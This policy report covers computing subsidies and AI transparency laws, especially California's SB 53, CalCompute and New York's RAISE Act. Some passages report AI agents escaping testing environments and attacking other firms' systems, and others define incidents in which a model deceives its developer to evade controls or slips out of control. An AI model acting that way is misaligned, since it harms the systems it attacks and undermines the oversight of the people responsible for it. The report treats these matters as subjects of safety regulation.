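# Computing subsidies and transparency mandates in frontier AI policy

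## Frontier models, public compute and disclosure duties

A computing subsidy, a tool of science and industrial policy, lowers what developers or researchers pay for the specialised chips that run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A transparency mandate is a form of safety regulation that legally requires AI developers to publish or report information about their models, safety practices or incidents. Lawmakers in several countries have combined the two, sometimes in a single statute and sometimes as two sides of a deal, often reasoning that disclosure rules may slow innovation and cheaper computing may speed it up.

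### What makes a model "frontier"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such a model with software that processes an enormous body of text, images and code, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, attributes recent improvements largely, though not exclusively, to increased scale. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

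Statutes need a coverage threshold, the level of training compute, revenue or spending above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers usually base it on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws), and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. Compute is a practical measure because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results exist only after development and user numbers only after release.

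The compute threshold is still a proxy for risk, and it is becoming outdated. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling, so a model below the threshold may come to match an older one above it. Meanwhile, the largest models keep growing past the threshold. When Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, around mid-2025, only two had estimates above 10^26. The largest training run Epoch AI now knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

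### What 10^26 operations cost

The usual yardstick for AI computing is Nvidia's H100 chip. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training it can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second. Real training runs lose much of that while data moves between chips, and 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable working figure, which gives 4×10^14 useful operations a second. The rest is division:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

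A cluster of 10,000 chips would take 289 days to complete the run. Renting the chips at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $174 million. These figures depend on the assumed efficiency. The run needs 93 million chip-hours at 30 per cent of peak and 56 million at 50 per cent.

Using a smaller cluster would help little, because the run would take longer. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that training runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal, and a 289-day run already lasts about nine and a half months. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years.

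The $2.50 price is a fair round number for 2026, though a little low for the end of the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. By 28 November the implied price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A developer that needs chips for most of a year would sign a contract instead of renting by the hour, so the research firm SemiAnalysis has the better series for this case. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

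| Price basis | Dollars per H100-hour | Rent for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $163 million |
| Round figure | 2.50 | $174 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $190 million |
| Implied price, 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | $205 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | $245 million |

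Newer chips do not necessarily make the job cheaper. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice the H100's work in an hour, but at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour, the same run would cost nearly $300 million. These prices are unstable, and in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described sudden excess supply.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. By the arithmetic above, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million once the price of an H100-hour falls below $1.44. The contract price in October 2025 was close to that, so the cost condition could have exempted models that met the compute condition.

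The cost of renting compute for one training run also understates the cost of developing a frontier model. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Salaries and data add to the cost.

### Who carries the duties and who gets the subsidies

For the leading developers, 10^26 operations is a small amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to perform that many operations in about 40 hours if the whole fleet did nothing else. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five developers in the estimates, equivalent to 615,000 H100s, and would have needed under five days.

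A university group or young company with a $1 million grant can buy about 340,000 H100-hours at the late-November price, enough for half of one per cent of the run. Model output reflects this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

Disclosure duties therefore usually fall on the firms with the most computing power, while subsidies usually go to those that lack it. American laws and bills widen this division by adding a revenue test, reserving the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which are developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A subsidy can hardly compensate a firm such as OpenAI for these duties if the firm doesn't receive it. Nor does a researcher using a public cluster benefit directly when OpenAI's reporting rules are relaxed.

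The division has exceptions. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest duties, and some forms of subsidy also reach the largest companies.

### Forms of computing subsidy

The most visible form of public compute is the state-owned cluster. A government buys chips, houses them at a university or national laboratory, and allots computing time to applicants. It decides who uses the cluster and for what purpose, but it pays upfront for equipment that newer chips soon outperform, and it needs engineers to run the machines.

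Vouchers require no construction: recipients get credit to spend with a commercial cloud company and can start within weeks. Much of the money then goes to the companies that dominate the market. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A voucher with a fixed dollar value also buys less when prices rise. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rising price of one-year H100 contracts cut what such a voucher could buy by 28 per cent.

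Under discounted rental, the government contracts with private data-centre operators and pays part of the hourly price. Users pay the rest, which gives them some reason not to waste chip time. The government can add capacity as demand appears, but it owns nothing when the contracts end.

These arrangements all provide public compute, which is computing capacity that a government owns, buys or subsidises and allots to researchers, start-ups or public bodies. Governments can also support computing in two other ways. A government may buy equity in a developer, which spends the money on chips. Taxpayers then share in the gains and losses, and the state gains a financial interest in a company that it may also have to regulate. Or a government may offer cheap land, tax relief or favourable electricity terms to whoever builds data centres, which mostly helps large companies.

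### Forms of transparency mandate

According to Bommasani and colleagues, any disclosure rule has to specify what information developers must give and to whom. Four instruments recur in frontier AI laws.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. It states which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what result would trigger extra safeguards, and who decides. A model report, often called a system card or model card, accompanies a particular release and gives the intended uses, the test results and any outside testing. A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong. Each law defines the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the authorities and sets a deadline. These reports often stay confidential because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet.

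Audits add a check by someone other than the developer. Some proposals assign audits to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses or certifies to examine models or developers' safety claims. One reason for outside checking is that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models. Another is that more people can do the testing. Bommasani and colleagues observe that thousands of people are willing to test AI models for risks, far more than any company employs for the purpose.

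Developers already disclose a good deal voluntarily, and at least twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, but the coverage is patchy. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects in use. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 the most capable models were also the least transparent.

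Disclosure rules are weaker than licensing or liability. Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. Under liability, it needs no permission but must pay damages if the model causes harm. A pure disclosure rule requires only truthful reporting, so a company that reports an alarming test result has complied and may still release the model.

In practice, disclosure duties overlap with other kinds of regulation. An audit that a model must pass before release is effectively a licence. Published documents can become evidence in a lawsuit. Some laws, including California's, require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. These laws regulate conduct as well as speech, though each company writes its own standard.

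### How disclosure might affect innovation

Critics of disclosure mandates describe several ways in which they could slow AI development:

- Compliance takes staff. Engineers and security specialists who write reports are not improving products during those hours.
- A release may have to wait for its paperwork, and a competitor may get there first.
- Published details may leak secrets. Some are commercial, such as a training method that a rival could copy, and others are weaknesses that attackers could exploit.
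- Developers may stay below a threshold on purpose. A firm that had planned a run of 1.1×10^26 operations could stop at 0.9×10^26 and accept a weaker model.
- States may write conflicting rules, so that a company must track several definitions and deadlines for what is really one event.
- Fixed costs favour incumbents. A compliance bill of $1 million a year is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a firm that earns $500 million and 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Exemptions for small firms soften this, but they leave a step that a growing firm must climb.

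Reporting duties face a legal objection as well as economic ones. In the United States, a reporting duty may count as compelled speech, though Bommasani and colleagues read the precedents as more favorable to disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Litigating the question would add cost and delay.

Disclosure duties may also help AI companies. Hospitals, banks and government departments may trust AI services more, and buy them sooner, if they can see how the supplier tested them. Techniques that trick one language model into ignoring its safeguards often work on others, so one company's report can help its rivals prevent the same failure. Developers may also gain legal certainty, because a company that can show it followed a recognised standard may face less exposure in court than one whose duties a judge works out after an accident. Disclosure also gives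 lawmakers evidence before they write stricter rules. An analysis by the research institute Brookings describes California's law as a way to learn what regulation is needed without halting AI development.

The two camps disagree partly about the current state of the industry. Bommasani and colleagues believe that developers can become more transparent with little or no harm to innovation, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Some scholars worry about "transparency washing," in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. In that case the public would bear the burdens of a mandate and see few of the benefits.

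### Three meanings of "balance"

Politicians often speak of balancing innovation and safety, and in this field the phrase covers three different activities.

Computing subsidies and transparency mandates compete for public money, since what a government spends on chips cannot also pay the officials who read incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Public budgets show only part of the tradeoff, however, because developers bear much of the expense of a transparency mandate.

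Legislators can also link computing funds and disclosure rules to strike a political bargain. Those who dislike disclosure rules may accept them in a bill that also promises computing for local universities, or a national government may offer money to states that give up their own rules. A reporting duty is more durable than a public computing cluster. It takes effect on a set date and stays in force until legislators repeal it, whereas the cluster needs funding every year and can fail without anyone voting against it.

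A single law can both subsidise computing and require disclosure, but it matters whether the two parts support each other. A statute could give independent researchers time on a public cluster to test the claims in developers' reports, or require users of subsidised chips to publish their results. It could also include both policies without connecting them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as combining published frameworks, incident reports and a call for a public computing cluster, but putting these in one statute does not by itself give outside testers computing time.

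## California: SB 53 and the CalCompute cluster

California's legislature passed bills in 2024 and 2025 that each placed safety duties on frontier developers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, called CalCompute. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 kept the plan for the cluster almost word for word but made the duties much lighter. The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, but CalCompute depended on later funding and does not yet exist.

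### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 regulated what developers did as well as what they published. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text, in which the first duties applied before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol, with senior staff responsible for making employees follow it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

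Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

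Under that ban, the state's Attorney General could sue a developer over its conduct even if everything it had published was true. To judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of firms that made similarly powerful models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for later violations. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost $174 million at $2.50 per H100-hour, which would put those limits at about $17 million and $52 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

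SB 1047 would also have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2026, and a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. An incident could include a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if its behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Cloud companies and anyone else running a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed, would have had to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

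The bill's subsidy was much less definite than the enforceable duties it gave large developers. The legislature declared that the state had an essential role in making computing power accessible to academic researchers and start-ups as well as large companies. A 14-member consortium would design CalCompute and report by 1 January 2026. But the bill named no sum, and its CalCompute section would take effect only if a budget act provided money.

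OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, so he probably cared more about how much SB 1047 required of developers than about how it selected models.

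### The case for "trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group's final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie study of SB 53's first year, takes its title from that phrase.

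The group started from the fact that developers know far more about the dangers of their models than lawmakers or customers do. Bommasani and colleagues think developers could disclose considerably more with little harm to other goals, such as protecting trade secrets. For the "verify" part, the group looked to outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

The group's argument supports a first round of disclosure, in which companies publish documents they already have, better than it supports a demanding system of verification. Publishing an existing test result takes little work, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody tested for. New tests take staff time, and letting outsiders run them exposes more of a company's secrets, so transparency again conflicts with innovation as the duties grow.

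SB 53 adopted the less demanding half of the group's recommendations. Wiener began the bill in early 2025 with CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and he added the disclosure duties in July, after the group had reported. The legislature's findings in the act, as AGORA reproduces them, repeat several of the group's principles nearly verbatim. But where the group named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency, the findings omit third-party evaluations.

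### What SB 53 requires

The act defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. A company that uses 8×10^25 operations on the initial training run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier developer, because the total is 1.1×10^26. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

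| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No duty | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
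| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The same |
| Misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | None about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no gagging contracts | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty for breaking disclosure rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

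Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination, loss of privacy and ordinary fraud.

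The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators. Because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason to write it vaguely. A promise to "conduct appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise to run four named tests. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

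Under the act, a system card counts as a model report if it contains the required information, so companies that already publish system cards have little more to do. Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

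Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will see only a yearly summary with names removed, starting in January 2027.

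The definition of a critical safety incident has large gaps. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it meets the 50-person or billion-dollar minimum. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a spy agency copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

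SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. An employee who is punished must show that the disclosure contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Only California's general whistleblower law protects an engineer outside the safety team who finds a worrying result.

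Only the Attorney General can sue over the disclosure duties, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores the 15-day deadline breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. The maximum fine is small for large developers, though it applies to each violation. The act is likely to rely on reputation and the fear of lawsuits at least as much as on fines.

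### Supporters, opponents and the amendments

The California Assembly's July committee analysis (2025) lists three sponsors of SB 53. Two of them, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, campaign on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and was interested in the bill in large part because of the cluster. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, its parent organisation, calls compute "the highway system of the AI revolution" in a quote on the UC CalCompute Coalition's website. CalCompute therefore helped to hold together groups with different aims, by giving people worried about the concentration of wealth a reason to back a bill about bioweapons and loss of control.

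Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but that powerful AI would be developed before Washington agreed on one. It already published a safety framework, so it had little to change, and a legal minimum would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by publishing less.

Opponents focused on the burden of separate state rules. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills risked violating the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association also lobbied against the bill.

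After a committee passed SB 53 by 10 votes to none, legislators amended it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly's September analysis (California Assembly, 2025). The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions once a year, which take effect only if the legislature acts. The July version protected contractors who reported risks, while the final act mentions only employees. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before passage.

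OpenAI's request that California recognize other regimes partly succeeded. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the act's, and developers may follow those standards instead. This option covers only incident reports, and developers get no credit for signing a European code. The act also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own catastrophic-risk rules for frontier developers. Federal law can override the act, and the federal government has since tried to create a law that would.

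### CalCompute without an appropriation

SB 53 calls for CalCompute to be a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform with staff to run it and train its users, housed within the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium must estimate the cost, suggest funding sources, and propose how to choose users and projects. Four seats go to universities and laboratories, three to unions, three to public advocates, and four to technical experts. Members are unpaid, and the consortium dissolves after it reports to the legislature, which it must do by 1 January 2027.

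The last sentence of SB 53's CalCompute section makes the section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". Newsom's signature therefore set the disclosure duties to take effect but did not create the cluster or the consortium that would plan it. The UC CalCompute Coalition also says that the consortium cannot form until the legislature provides the money.

StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that CalCompute dropped out of the following state budget during the May 2026 review. A revenue shortage does not fully explain this. The California Budget Center (2026) notes that the revised budget forecast $16.8 billion more revenue over three years than the January version, although California was also losing billions in federal funds. The appropriation needed to start planning could have been small, since the consortium's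 members draw no salary. But CalCompute had to compete with health care and other services hit by the federal cuts, and SB 53 did not require legislators to fund it.

An independent group then took over the planning. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had already been working with the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the official consortium, and that the agency "gave us their blessing". The new consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, and people from New York's public computing project, Empire AI. It is working out which institutions have computing capacity, which lack it and how they might share it.

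The group expects to publish its report by 1 January 2027, the date in the statute, but the report will not have the standing SB 53 describes. The section is not in operation because it has no appropriation, so the deadline appears to bind nobody. The secretary of the agency and the legislature's leaders did not appoint the members, and the unions and public advocates have no guaranteed seats. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official listing of reports owed to the legislature, still showed the due date and no filing.

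The group also wants the cluster built, so legislators will have good reason to get a second estimate of the costs. It shares a website with the UC CalCompute Coalition, which describes itself as an independent, community-led effort to support the project. An appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, sought private money to write the framework report and listed "generating momentum" for state funding as one measure of success.

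Meanwhile, in June 2026, Newsom announced a contract that gives California's state agencies Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at half price. The contract helps civil servants with their work, but it doesn't help a university group that wants to train or examine its own model. It also makes the state a customer of a company it regulates.

### Verifiers, auditors and a revived kill switch

The politics of AI safety changed quickly in the late summer of 2026. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, a CalMatters article, that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. Public alarm grew, and some industry leaders called for slower development. The incidents also exposed gaps in SB 53's definitions. If an escaped agent hacks another firm but hurts nobody and does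 less than $1 billion of damage, the incident is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI in early September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, establishes a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The two laws begin to build a profession of qualified inspectors, which SB 53 had not done, but they do not change frontier developers' duties under SB 53.

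On 18 September the governor went further. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs, ahead of the 2028 date for certification in SB 813. It also asked the agency for advice, by 16 November, on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories for regular audits and evaluations;
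- having IVOs verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that developers already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control of the kind just reported.

A governor can direct state agencies by executive order but cannot impose new duties of this kind on companies, so each change needs legislation. The bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier had included both the kill switch and the outside audits.

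The agency's report goes further than SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state write baseline safety standards for AI companies and that independent bodies check compliance during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to meet these standards in addition to following their own rules, as SB 53 already requires. Under the proposal, the state could itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down and let the Attorney General ask a court for an order. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

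The proposals would count a company as a large developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. This would include well-funded start-ups with few sales. *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supportive reactions, quotes AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcoming the change.

### Paying for outside tests

The November report also proposes a new purpose for CalCompute and, for the first time, a source of income. StateScoop reports that the agency wants a publicly owned cluster where independent researchers could test advanced systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security weaknesses. The state would fund it by adding a percentage surcharge to the fees that AI developers pay IVOs to inspect their models.

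SB 53 did not connect CalCompute to its disclosure duties. Under the November plan, the companies' payments would support researchers who can check the companies' disclosures and could also catch mistakes by the IVOs. The cluster's budget would no longer depend entirely on the legislature's yearly decisions.

One recent investigation shows why testers need money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, and ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. Few university groups could find that much money themselves. But an investigator that relies on an AI company to pay for its work is obviously less independent, even if both sides behave honestly.

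The surcharge would probably raise a modest amount. If developers paid IVOs a total of $100 million a year and the surcharge were 5 per cent, CalCompute would receive $5 million a year. At the late-November price of $2.95 per H100-hour, that would rent 1.7 million hours, or about 190 chips running all year. It could instead pay for a dozen inquiries the size of METR's. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million H100-hours, so a cluster with this income could support a good deal of testing but would never train a frontier model.

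Researchers also need more than chips to test Claude or GPT. The developers keep the weights on their own machines, and outsiders normally pay to query the models. A public cluster is immediately useful for testing models whose weights anyone can download, and for analysing large volumes of results. To examine a closed model in depth, researchers would also need a legal right of access. Developers could place a copy of the weights on CalCompute, but that would give thieves another target. Inspectors could work inside the laboratories, as the executive order suggests for IVOs, but then they would need the public cluster less.

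Because the surcharge raises the price of safety checks, it works properly only if developers have to buy them. If companies may choose among IVOs, a cheap and lenient one would save them money on both the fee and the surcharge. The surcharge also raises money only if developers pay the IVOs. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI observed that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays and selects them. If the state hired the IVOs itself to protect their independence, developers would pay no fees to which the surcharge could apply.

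California's constitution may limit what the money can buy. It treats most state charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it exempts charges that cover the reasonable costs of regulation. There is a fair case for applying that exemption to computing time for testing regulated models, but a much weaker one for applying it to computing time for a start-up or a hospital charity.

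A cluster that depends on fees from safety inspections will tend to serve safety inspectors first, which matters to the people who have campaigned longest for it. Romo supports the agency's recommendations but calls safety testing "such a small aspect" of the project, whose larger purpose is to give communities some control over the technology. Universities and non-profits that hoped for general access could get a smaller share of the cluster, even though it would be better funded.

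Those who opposed SB 53 for adding another set of state rules have a stronger objection to the November plan. A company that already writes safety documents can give similar ones to two states without much trouble, but different mandatory standards in each state could require different engineering. The surcharge would also make developers pay for computing they do not use. Safety groups reply that recent escapes show that voluntary standards are inadequate, and some want the state to move faster. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

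The decision now falls largely to Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor. He has promised to work with the legislature from January to put safety standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He did not mention CalCompute in his statement.

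## New York: the RAISE Act and Empire AI

New York keeps its computing subsidy separate from its disclosure rules. In 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI, a consortium that builds shared supercomputers for the state's research institutions. It is already running its second machine, while California's CalCompute still has no appropriation. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the legislature passed in June 2025, regulates frontier developers and provides no computing.

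### Empire AI

Empire AI's *Who We Are* lists ten members: the state and city university systems (SUNY and CUNY), six private universities (Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rochester, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Rochester Institute of Technology), Mount Sinai's medical school and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. The computers are for academic researchers, so start-ups do not benefit directly.

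The consortium's total funding exceeds $500 million, and the state may provide up to $340 million of that as capital, according to CNYBJ, a business journal. Members also help pay for the machines. Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium* (2025) reports that when the consortium expanded in 2025, Hochul proposed $90 million in state capital, new members were to contribute $50 million, and SUNY was to add $25 million over ten years.

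HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) describes three phases of Empire AI, all at the University at Buffalo. A gift from the Simons Foundation paid for the first machine, Alpha, which opened in October 2024. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country, with 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for running them. The permanent centre, Gamma, should be complete by the end of 2027, though Empire AI had promised it for 2026 in a 2025 press release.

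Alpha has supported more than 130 projects, and over 300 were waiting to use Beta when it opened. In early projects described by Empire AI, researchers studied how malaria affects gut microbes and how the brain makes decisions. Others built tools to read lung-cancer scans and to adapt speech therapy to children with special needs.

If 300 projects shared Beta equally, each share would be worth about $133,000. That is a lot for a medical research group, but even Beta's full price is less than a quarter of the $174 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 operations. Empire AI therefore helps people who use AI in science much more than those trying to build frontier models.

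### From the first bill to the final text

The RAISE Act's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, first proposed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), introduced that March, required a yearly independent audit and capped fines at 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15 per cent for later violations.

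A free-market coalition argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* that such fines would punish companies for investing in research. Legislators replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. This left the limits unchanged for a developer that had spent $200 million on training compute, but cut the maximum first fine from $100 million to $10 million for one that had spent $2 billion. Legislators also dropped the audit before passing the bill on 12 June 2025.

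The version legislators passed still banned developers from releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to write a safety protocol before release and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

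New York's governor can bargain over a bill after it passes. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the legislature usually holds a controversial bill until the governor asks for it. The governor may then agree to sign in return for "chapter amendments", changes that legislators promise to pass as a separate bill. No formal rule enforces the promise, but no legislature has yet broken one. Hochul has negotiated such amendments on about one bill in seven.

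Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act's whole text with wording from California's SB 53. Legislators won back some of their provisions, and she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces the amending bill from its introduction in January to Hochul's signature on 27 March 2026. The June version would have taken effect 90 days after signing, but the final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

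| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to frontier developers with | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
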